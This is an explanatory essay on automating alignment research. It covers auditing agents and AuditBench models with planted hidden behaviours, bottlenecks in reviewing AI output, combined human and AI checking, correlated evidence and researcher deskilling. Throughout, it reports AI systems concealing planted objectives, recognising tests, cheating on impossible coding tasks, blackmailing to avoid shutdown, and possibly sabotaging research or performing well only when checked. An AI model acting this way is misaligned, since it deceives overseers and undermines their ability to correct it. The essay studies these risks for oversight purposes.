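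Models are now taking over some of the grouping. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline in which a language model uses descriptions of the features to sort them into supernodes. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as those people made. Some of the prompts were two-step questions about capitals, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the model has to identify Texas first. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 such prompts.

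This is fast progress on work that recently seemed to need people. But the researchers knew in advance which intermediate step to look for, and automated measures of interpretability have the weaknesses that Heap and colleagues exposed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts, and points out that researchers often don't check automatic labels by intervention.

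Someone also has to notice what a graph leaves out. Circuit tracing doesn't explain why a model moves information from one word to another. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have little influence, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts through the part of the process their method leaves out.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers who lack a reliable score can instead plant a flaw in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them the objective.

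Anthropic later gave the job to agents. According to the summary in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of its attempts. The success rate was 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many attempts, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling many attempts helped surprisingly little. Either the attempts tended to miss the same things, or correct findings got lost among the wrong ones.

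Agents with narrower jobs did better. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent built tests for behaviours the researchers chose, and 88% of those tests measured what they were supposed to. Another agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic used this second agent in the safety assessment of Claude 4.

The most thorough test is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent found it about 37% of the time when it could only chat with a model, and more than half the time when it had the best tools.

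Those tools test the target model without looking inside it. A second model writes many varied prompts, and the tools return the target's responses to the agent. One target gave glowing feedback only to Anthropic researchers. When a tool prompted it to write messages as a user might, it wrote some in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and those messages exposed the behaviour.

Interpretability tools had mixed results. The best was a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It raised the success rate for one behaviour from 0% to 88% under one type of training, but its answers were often too vague in other cases. Lists of active features helped occasionally.

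Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output separately and found that it often contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour even when the agent failed to. Agents typically used a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as an unimportant quirk. A person reading the same output might do better, but the study didn't test that.

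These success rates overstate what an agent would contribute to a real audit. The agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and one match counted as a success. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so someone has to investigate each one. People also devised the planted behaviours, and a flaw that arises during ordinary training may look quite different.

### Deciding what an explanation means for safety

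People still make the final decision in at least some of Anthropic's audits. In one exercise, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an auditing agent five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage work, and asked the human to predict which three.

False reports fell from 29% to 3% in the honesty project, but the team still has to rule out that the model merely learned to recognise tests. An agent searches the features active on the impossible tasks and finds one it describes as "exams and evaluations", with a score of 0.9. The score means that the feature tends to be active on text that looks like a test, but it doesn't show that the feature has anything to do with the model's honesty.

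The team suppresses the feature and runs the tasks again. If false reports rise to 20%, the model's ability to recognise tests probably explains much of the improvement, though the team should check that suppressing an unrelated feature doesn't also raise the rate. If false reports stay at 3%, the model may be more honest, or it may recognise tests through other features that the agent missed. Someone has to decide how much more searching would be enough to justify a release.

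Models first took over the work of labelling large numbers of features, and the quality of the scores used to judge those labels now limits how much people gain from it. If the pipeline correctly labels 20 features that help a model recognise tests, but gives the same label to 100 unrelated ones, only 17% of the candidates are real. Searching twice as many features of the same kind would double both numbers and leave that share unchanged. Cutting the false labels from 100 to 50 would raise it to 29% and save the team 50 investigations.

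## Can people check research as fast as AI produces it?

A team that has to investigate 120 suspicious features to find 20 real ones may run out of time before it finds them all. The same can happen wherever AI produces results faster than people can check them. Software developers and mathematicians are already running short of review capacity, the amount of research output that people can check properly in a given time. Formal proofs and AI reviewers can save people a lot of work, but they help least with the fuzzy judgments that matter most for safety.

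### When output grows and review time doesn't

Suppose AI agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are right. A careful check takes an hour, and it passes 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. On average, the team accepts 9.5 right results and 9 wrong ones, so only 51% of what it accepts is right. The check is fairly good, but the agents produce nine times as many wrong results as right ones. If half of the agents' results were right, 90% of the accepted ones would be right.

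Now suppose the agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are right, and the team still has 100 hours. It could check 100 results as carefully as before and ignore the rest, but then it would gain nothing from the extra output and leave about 90 right results unread. Or it could spend six minutes on each of the 1,000. If such a quick check passes 90% of right results and 30% of wrong ones, the team accepts 90 right results and 270 wrong ones, so only 25% of the results it accepts are right.

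Quick checks are probably becoming less reliable, too. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, which was harmless while good writing took effort. AI now writes competent academic prose on demand, and one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

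### How one company coped

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

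The table applies the percentages in the study to a period in which developers used to open 100 pull requests.

| What people did with the pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with a written comment increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. So people's capacity for careful review barely changed, and nearly all the additional code went through with a silent approval or no human review. Some silent approvals may follow careful reading, but most reviewers probably did not read twice as much code with the same care. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19%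 to 84%.

Review also became slower. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework probably wasn't the cause. Overall waiting times later fell, but mainly because the company sent fewer pull requests through careful human review.

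Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. A wrong conclusion about a model's safety may also be harder to notice than a software bug.

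Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review it fast enough, it says, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development". It has seen a similar bottleneck in computer security, where Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and cyber defence became limited by how fast people could fix them.

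### Checking 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be a good case for fast checking, because a computer can verify a proof once someone has formalised it, which means writing it in a formal language such as Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, which filled 249 pages, and included a formal proof of each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean only has to check that the formal statement matches the claim, and doesn't have to follow the argument.

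On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). If one mathematician took two weeks to check each group, checking them all would take about 15 years.

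Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*).

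Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that is a lower limit on the share with serious errors, because most of the checking remains to be done. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors. If he is right, these results are easier to check than those in the example, where 90% are wrong.

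People also have to check that a formal proof matches the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, so it gives no assurance to a mathematician trying to learn the paper's method.

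Some of the October manuscripts are hard to learn from. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. Alignment researchers would need both to know that a result is correct and to understand it, because they have to judge whether a method will still work on the next model.

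OpenAI recruited some reviewers before it announced its next major results on 26 October. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the checks on OpenAI's claimed disproof of a hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be, and that two of them helped formulate that hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI is holding back a 1,147-page physics proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. Arranging reviews in advance makes better use of the few people who can judge such work, but it doesn't increase their number. Mathematicians are also adding to the amount of work that needs checking. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

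### What the remedies would do for the example

The table compares several ways of handling the 1,000 results with 100 hours of human time. The figures depend on assumptions explained below.

| What the team does | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 100 carefully and ignores the rest | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| Checks all 1,000 quickly | 90 | 270 | 25% |
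| Uses formal proofs where it can, then checks carefully | 47 | 7 | 86% |
| Has AI screen everything, then checks 100 survivors (independent errors) | 49 | 5 | 91% |
| Does the same, but people miss half of the errors AI missed | 49 | 24 | 67% |
| Lets AI decide when it is confident and people decide the rest | 91 | 78 | 54% |

**Formal proofs and tests.** If 42 of the 100 right results have a formal proof, and a person spends half an hour confirming that each one proves the intended claim, 79 hours remain for the other 958 results. Only 6% of those are right, and only 38% of the ones people accept are right, so results without a formal proof deserve more suspicion than before.

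Tests can check code, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. In alignment research, they can confirm that a scoring program adds up scores correctly. But a computer can't prove that a model is honest, because researchers have no agreed formal statement of that claim.

**AI reviewers.** The table is based on the assumption that an AI reviewer is as accurate as a careful person. The reviewer passes 185 results, and people have time to check 100 of them. The benefit of having both AI and people check results shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, as with other decisions they share.

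In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 82% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two people, so a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second person would. The study measured overlap in the criticisms reviewers made, which is only weak evidence of how often they miss the same errors.

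*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought they missed points that a person would probably have caught. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If an AI reviewer likewise removed three of the nine wrong results that people accepted in the original example, without rejecting any right ones, the share of accepted results that are right would rise from 51% to 61%.

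AI can also help researchers before they submit work for review. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that in trials at two other conferences, 35% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. If such fixes raised the share of correct results from 10% to 20%, then 70% of the results that passed a careful check would be correct, instead of 51%.

**Sampling.** The team can check 100 of the 1,000 results at random and estimate that about one in ten is right, but it doesn't learn which of the other 900 to use. Sampling is better for deciding whether to trust a whole batch, such as an agent's labels on thousands of transcripts. Small samples can also miss many mistakes. The audit in *AutoAnalysis* found none in 30 papers, which is still compatible with mistakes in up to about 10% of papers. If one of the 1,000 results contains a dangerous mistake, a sample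 of 100 has only a 10% chance of including it.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A team can send people the cases in which AI is least confident, instead of a random sample. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind as a form of amplified oversight, or using AI to help people supervise AI. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Skilled human raters had already supplied the correct answers for 1,918 sentences.

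1. An AI rater searched the web, picked out quotations and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of valid attempts that agreed counted as its confidence.
2. Online workers, 475 in all, judged the same sentences without AI help. The researchers hadn't selected them for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received about 5.5 judgments, and the majority decided.
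3. The researchers used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the people's answer otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with AI-selected evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

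The combination did better than either people or the AI alone because the AI was much less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about, while people's accuracy fell less. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is, but a range of other thresholds also worked.

They then tested nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences, with a separate group of people for each and one more group without help. The main ones had these effects on accuracy, compared with no help:

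| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | Better | Worse |
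| The verdict with quotations and reasoning | Better | Worse |

The last two kinds of help led people to rely too much on the AI. With the verdict, quotations and reasoning, people were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they made more mistakes by following it when it was wrong. Only quotations without a verdict or reasoning clearly raised overall accuracy, probably because people still had to reach their own conclusion.

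Quotations no longer made a clear difference in a later round, when the workers had had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. With practised workers who had no help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

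For a team short of time, the main benefit is that people had to check only 15% of the sentences. But the reported accuracies imply that the AI was confidently wrong on about 125 of the remaining sentences, which no person would have seen. These errors make up about three-quarters of the mistakes left in the best combination, and helping people with the uncertain sentences can't remove them.

The gain may also be smaller elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments added only 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of AI alone, because people were right and AI wrong on just 8.9% of items. And when most results are wrong, even a check with 91.3% accuracy can let many of them through. If that accuracy were the same for right and wrong results, the team in the example would accept 91 right results and 78 wrong ones. It would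 also have 100 hours for 146 uncertain cases, or about 41 minutes each.

### Where people should spend their hours

In the honesty project, the team can leave most of the code to tests and AI reviewers, and check the transcript labels by sampling. A person should still read the test environment in full, because a mistake there affects every run, and an AI reviewer may miss it for the same reason as the agent that made it.

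The release decision also needs full attention. It comes up only once per model, so people can spend weeks on it, but it may depend on many results that they had little time to check. If it depends on 20 independent results, each with a 91% chance of being right (the best figure in the comparison above), the chance that all of them are right is only about 15%. If the team can base the decision on five results instead, the chance is about 62%. A second careful, independent check of those five would raise it to about 95%. This check would take just five more hours, but it helps only if people can recognise a mistake when they look for it.

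## Can human judgment be trusted on the tasks left to people?

Mixed teams leave people the tasks that AI does badly, which helps only if people do them well. On some of these tasks, people may fail to recognise a mistake however long they look. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment of the answers is systematically flawed, so that people's mistakes tend in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes something look like a bus, but people almost always get it right. Deciding whether an experiment shows that a model is honest is also fuzzy, and people may often get it wrong.

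Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways in which alignment bootstrapping could fail. AI agents might sabotage the research on purpose, or the team might find no way to align the next model and know that it had failed. In the case they worry about, the agents aren't scheming, the research looks convincing, and the developer confidently releases a misaligned model. They argue as follows:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model is safe.
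2. Researchers therefore have to judge what indirect evidence shows, and combine many linked pieces of it.
3. People are systematically wrong at both.
4. Mistakes in AI-made research are harder to spot than mistakes in human research.
5. The developer may release the model before a mistake shows.

Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith are more optimistic. Both wrote before the paper came out in May 2026, but their reasons are relevant to several of these steps.

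### How much do the safety scores show?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's automated audits found large improvements in alignment during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple fixes worked well; for example, Anthropic used some extra training data to cut agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to almost zero.

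Leike's best guess is that only a small part of the improvement comes from models recognising the audits as tests, though he can't say whether this holds for other companies' models. His team looked into this and found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After they removed it, the model was less aware of tests and also behaved better.

This is good evidence that developers can fix the misbehaviour they know how to provoke, in models whose work people can still read. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode". Once models do things that people don't understand, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

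Others who see progress also doubt it is enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned, despite its title.

### How good are people at judging research?

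Bowkis and colleagues take their main evidence from the history of science. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct the error because they could test the claims of their field. Such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

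The history shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but not that alignment researchers are misreading their evidence today, and the paper doesn't measure how often they do. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that alignment depends on human judgments at every stage, but that researchers have hardly examined how people make them. The weaknesses they list include bias, limited attention, trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty checking work outside one's expertise.

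Some evidence comes from studies of AI research. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers expected AI-written ideas to work better than human ones, but the AI-written ideas didn't. None of Anthropic's researchers predicted how their agents would cheat on weak-to-strong training. Researchers found both mistakes by running experiments, which isn't possible for every safety question.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because of people's record with normal science. Besides normal science and conceptual research, he describes a third kind that is easier still to check:

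| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a measure improved | Reducing the rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | Ask whether the experiment was sound and the explanation fits the data | Finding out why the rate fell |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a whole safety strategy is sound |

Much of alignment research is normal science, so it shares its evaluation problems with biology, physics and AI development. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems because they want AI to cure diseases and design products, and alignment researchers could borrow the solutions. But Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and that the solutions might arrive after AI has begun to improve itself very quickly.

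He also thinks any adequate case for a model's safety is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. So he and Bowkis and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their work suggest, since he is optimistic mainly about the experiments and they are pessimistic mainly about what people conclude from them.

Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith points out that if a laboratory wants AI to match the best human researchers, it must first decide who they are.

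### When a hundred studies count as nine

A team can reach the wrong conclusion even if every study it relies on is sound. If the studies share assumptions, their errors tend to go in the same direction, and a hundred of them provide much less evidence than they appear to.

Suppose n studies measure the same thing equally precisely, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent studies:

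n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 studies and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9.

| Number of studies | Worth in independent studies if r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between studies, no amount of research of the same kind provides more evidence than ten independent studies. AI makes it easy to run 1,000 studies instead of 100, but the extra 900 add less evidence than one independent study would.

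Correlation between the studies' errors can determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the developer requires a safety score of 50, each study is typically off by 10 points, and 100 studies average 55. If the model's true score were only 50, studies with independent errors would average 55 or more about once in 3.5 million times. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would happen about once in 15 times.

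Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave like people. Suppose each paper's method has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the methods failed independently, all ten would miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every method fails when it is, the chance that all ten miss the scheming model is about 10%.

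Studies can have correlated errors because the same AI model wrote them, because their reviewers share biases, or because a whole field uses the same methods. A shared interpretability technique is easy to spot, but a weak correlation is much harder to detect. A team would need about 400 pairs of studies whose errors it already knew to have a 50% chance of telling a correlation of 0.1 from zero.

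The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. A similar mistake contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had estimated the links between mortgage defaults using data from years when house prices were rising.

Safety engineers have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think these may help. A team could also base its decision on a few key papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to understand. But if an agent chooses the papers, the team has to trust the agent's judgment about which ones matter.

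### Why AI-made mistakes may be harder to spot

**Training rewards work that looks right.** Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training on their feedback removes the mistakes they catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now find 9 mistakes instead of 50, so the agent seems to have improved enormously, but they still miss 41, down from 50.

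**AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't.** A careful reviewer could notice some of them, such as the file name that gives away a test. But models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. In the honesty project, an agent might write the impossible tasks in a style that the new model recognises as another AI's, and no person would see anything wrong.

**Copies of a model share its blind spots.** A comment on *Alignment is not solved* points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model writes every study and wrongly counts evasive answers as honest, every study will contain that mistake.

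**Reviewers have more research to connect.** Twenty papers form 190 pairs that could share a flaw, while 2,000 papers form about two million. Reviewers who are short of time are even less likely to notice shared flaws.

**People may be unable to follow an AI's argument.** An agent might learn a pattern by comparing millions of training runs and conclude from it that a model is honest. If the agent can't put the pattern into human concepts, people can't find flaws in its reasoning.

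Agents could make these problems worse if they start inventing the measures of success. Suppose an agent devises an honesty score that rewards vague answers. Every later method that improves the score will make models vaguer, and the research will appear to show steady progress.

This step of the argument is mostly a forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, according to Anthropic documentation that Bowkis and colleagues cite. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

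Leike thinks people will be able to supervise a human-level automated researcher because alignment is their own field and they can read its work. This is a good answer to the worry about arguments that nobody can follow, at least until AI becomes much better than people, but it answers the other worries less well because people can understand a paper and still miss its flaws.

### Judging how the research was made

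People usually judge research by both its content and how it was produced. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. He gives the example of a reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate, and who can examine the book itself or find out how its authors produced it.

Researchers usually have good reason to believe that their human colleagues are trying to do good work. They have much less reason to believe this of an AI system, which may have learned to please its reviewers. Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to study how AI systems behave on questions that people can check, and how this behaviour carries over to questions they can't. Interpretability could also help by providing evidence about how a system produced its output, which matters more as people become less able to judge the output itself.

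In the honesty project, the team could give its agent 50 old experiments whose results people have since explained. If the agent finds the right explanation for 45 of them, the team has some reason to trust its explanation of the fall in false reports. But people have solved all of these cases, and the agent might do worse on one that people can't solve. A scheming model could also distort the evidence by doing good work only on questions it expects people to check.

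### Mistakes that show only after release

In most research, a mistake that reviewers miss causes trouble later, and someone corrects it. Charlie Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) emphasises that this correction depends on being able to try something safely, see what happens and adjust. A developer whose new training method makes a model worse at mathematics loses some time and money. A developer who wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe may discover the mistake only when the model does harm.

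Leike expects automated researchers to arrive through many small improvements, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. Gradual progress helps with mistakes that become visible at each step, but much less if a model behaves well until it has a chance to cause serious harm.

A cautious developer could also give AI-made research less weight, perhaps by counting a thousand AI papers as ten good human ones. This would make overconfidence less likely, but the developer would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive. It would also have to know how much to discount the research, which is another hard-to-supervise question.

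### Can training improve AI's judgment?

People can't reliably grade the answers to hard-to-supervise tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues look for other ways to train AI to do these tasks well. They see two main options, neither of which is ready.

One approach is generalisation, in which developers train a model on a task that people can check and hope the skill carries over to one they can't. For example, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then have it design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict the wrong thing. To trust the result, researchers would need either a good theory of how skills carry over or some way to check the harder task.

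The other approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. An AI system might break a large question into smaller ones, or two systems might debate until a person only has to settle the point that decides the debate. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, though, and existing methods can't properly recombine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another. Carlsmith also doubts that a crowd of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way. But he only needs these methods to work for AI at the level of top human experts, which is much easier than supervising superintelligence.

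Researchers can test both options on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, and finished research too recent for the model to have learned about. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them.

Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help. He still thinks automated alignment research can go ahead, because researchers could write detailed marking schemes for areas that don't yet have a measure of progress. Where models lack taste, they could try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate those many times.

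Replication is a good way to rule out luck, but it doesn't remove a mistake the replications share. If copies of the same model do the replications and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten replications provide less evidence than two independent ones.

### Tasks that neither partner does reliably

Several tasks in the honesty project are probably of this kind:

| Task | Why people may get it wrong | Why AI may get it wrong |
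|---|---|---|
| Disguise the test | They can't see all the clues a model might use to recognise it | It may leave such clues in what it writes |
| Explain the fall in false reports | They may never think of the right explanation | It may have learned to give explanations that reviewers like |
| Judge what the result shows about safety | They have few past cases with known answers to learn from | It learned partly from the same flawed human judgments |
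| Combine the result with other studies | They can't see many of the links between studies | It may have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote them |

Bowkis and colleagues also consider choosing research directions hard to supervise. Choosing the wrong question is probably less dangerous than misreading an answer, because it mostly wastes time, but it becomes dangerous if the team never studies the fault that matters most.

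Hiring more people can cover AI's weaknesses where people are strong, but it can make matters worse where human judgment is systematically wrong. Suppose the members of a panel vote independently on whether a result shows that a model is safe. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time on a panel of 11 and 98% of the time on a panel of 101. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%.

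Nobody knows which of these cases better describes safety judgments. A laboratory could learn something by having its researchers judge old studies whose conclusions later proved right or wrong, but the hardest questions have no settled answers to check against.

The team can also look for evidence with different weaknesses. In the honesty project, it could combine its test with a study of the model's features and a check of real coding sessions in which the model had no reason to suspect a test. The same people would interpret all of this, so some errors would still be correlated. But four studies with uncorrelated errors would be stronger evidence than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

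## Do researchers lose their judgment by relying on AI?

Human judgment can also get worse over time. When AI does most of the research, people get less practice at the work that taught them to judge research in the first place. This could do three kinds of harm:

- A skilled researcher gets rusty, because skills decay without use.
- A beginner never becomes skilled, because AI does the tasks she would have learned from.
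- Either of them comes to believe she understands more than she does.

Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. An illusion of understanding is different, because a person may know as much as before but misjudge where her knowledge ends. There is good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker, and nobody seems to have tested either effect on alignment researchers.

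### The operator kept for emergencies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. The operator then needs more skill than normal, because something unusual is going wrong, but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

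Classroom lessons don't make up for this. Operators develop a working knowledge of the plant only by applying that knowledge and getting feedback, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may need the most spending on training.

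Today's alignment researchers are like that first generation, since they learned by running their own experiments. They have more time than a plant operator, who may have to act within seconds. But they may not find out that they have accepted a wrong explanation, while an operator usually learns of a mistake.

Research judgment may also be the kind of skill that fades fastest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study of pilots by Casner and colleagues, in which automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened the pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

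### What programmers learned with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

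The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% gap, though it is about 15% of the available points. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one, and Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by resolving these errors themselves. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

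Screen recordings showed six ways of using AI, with very different results:

| How people used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
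| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

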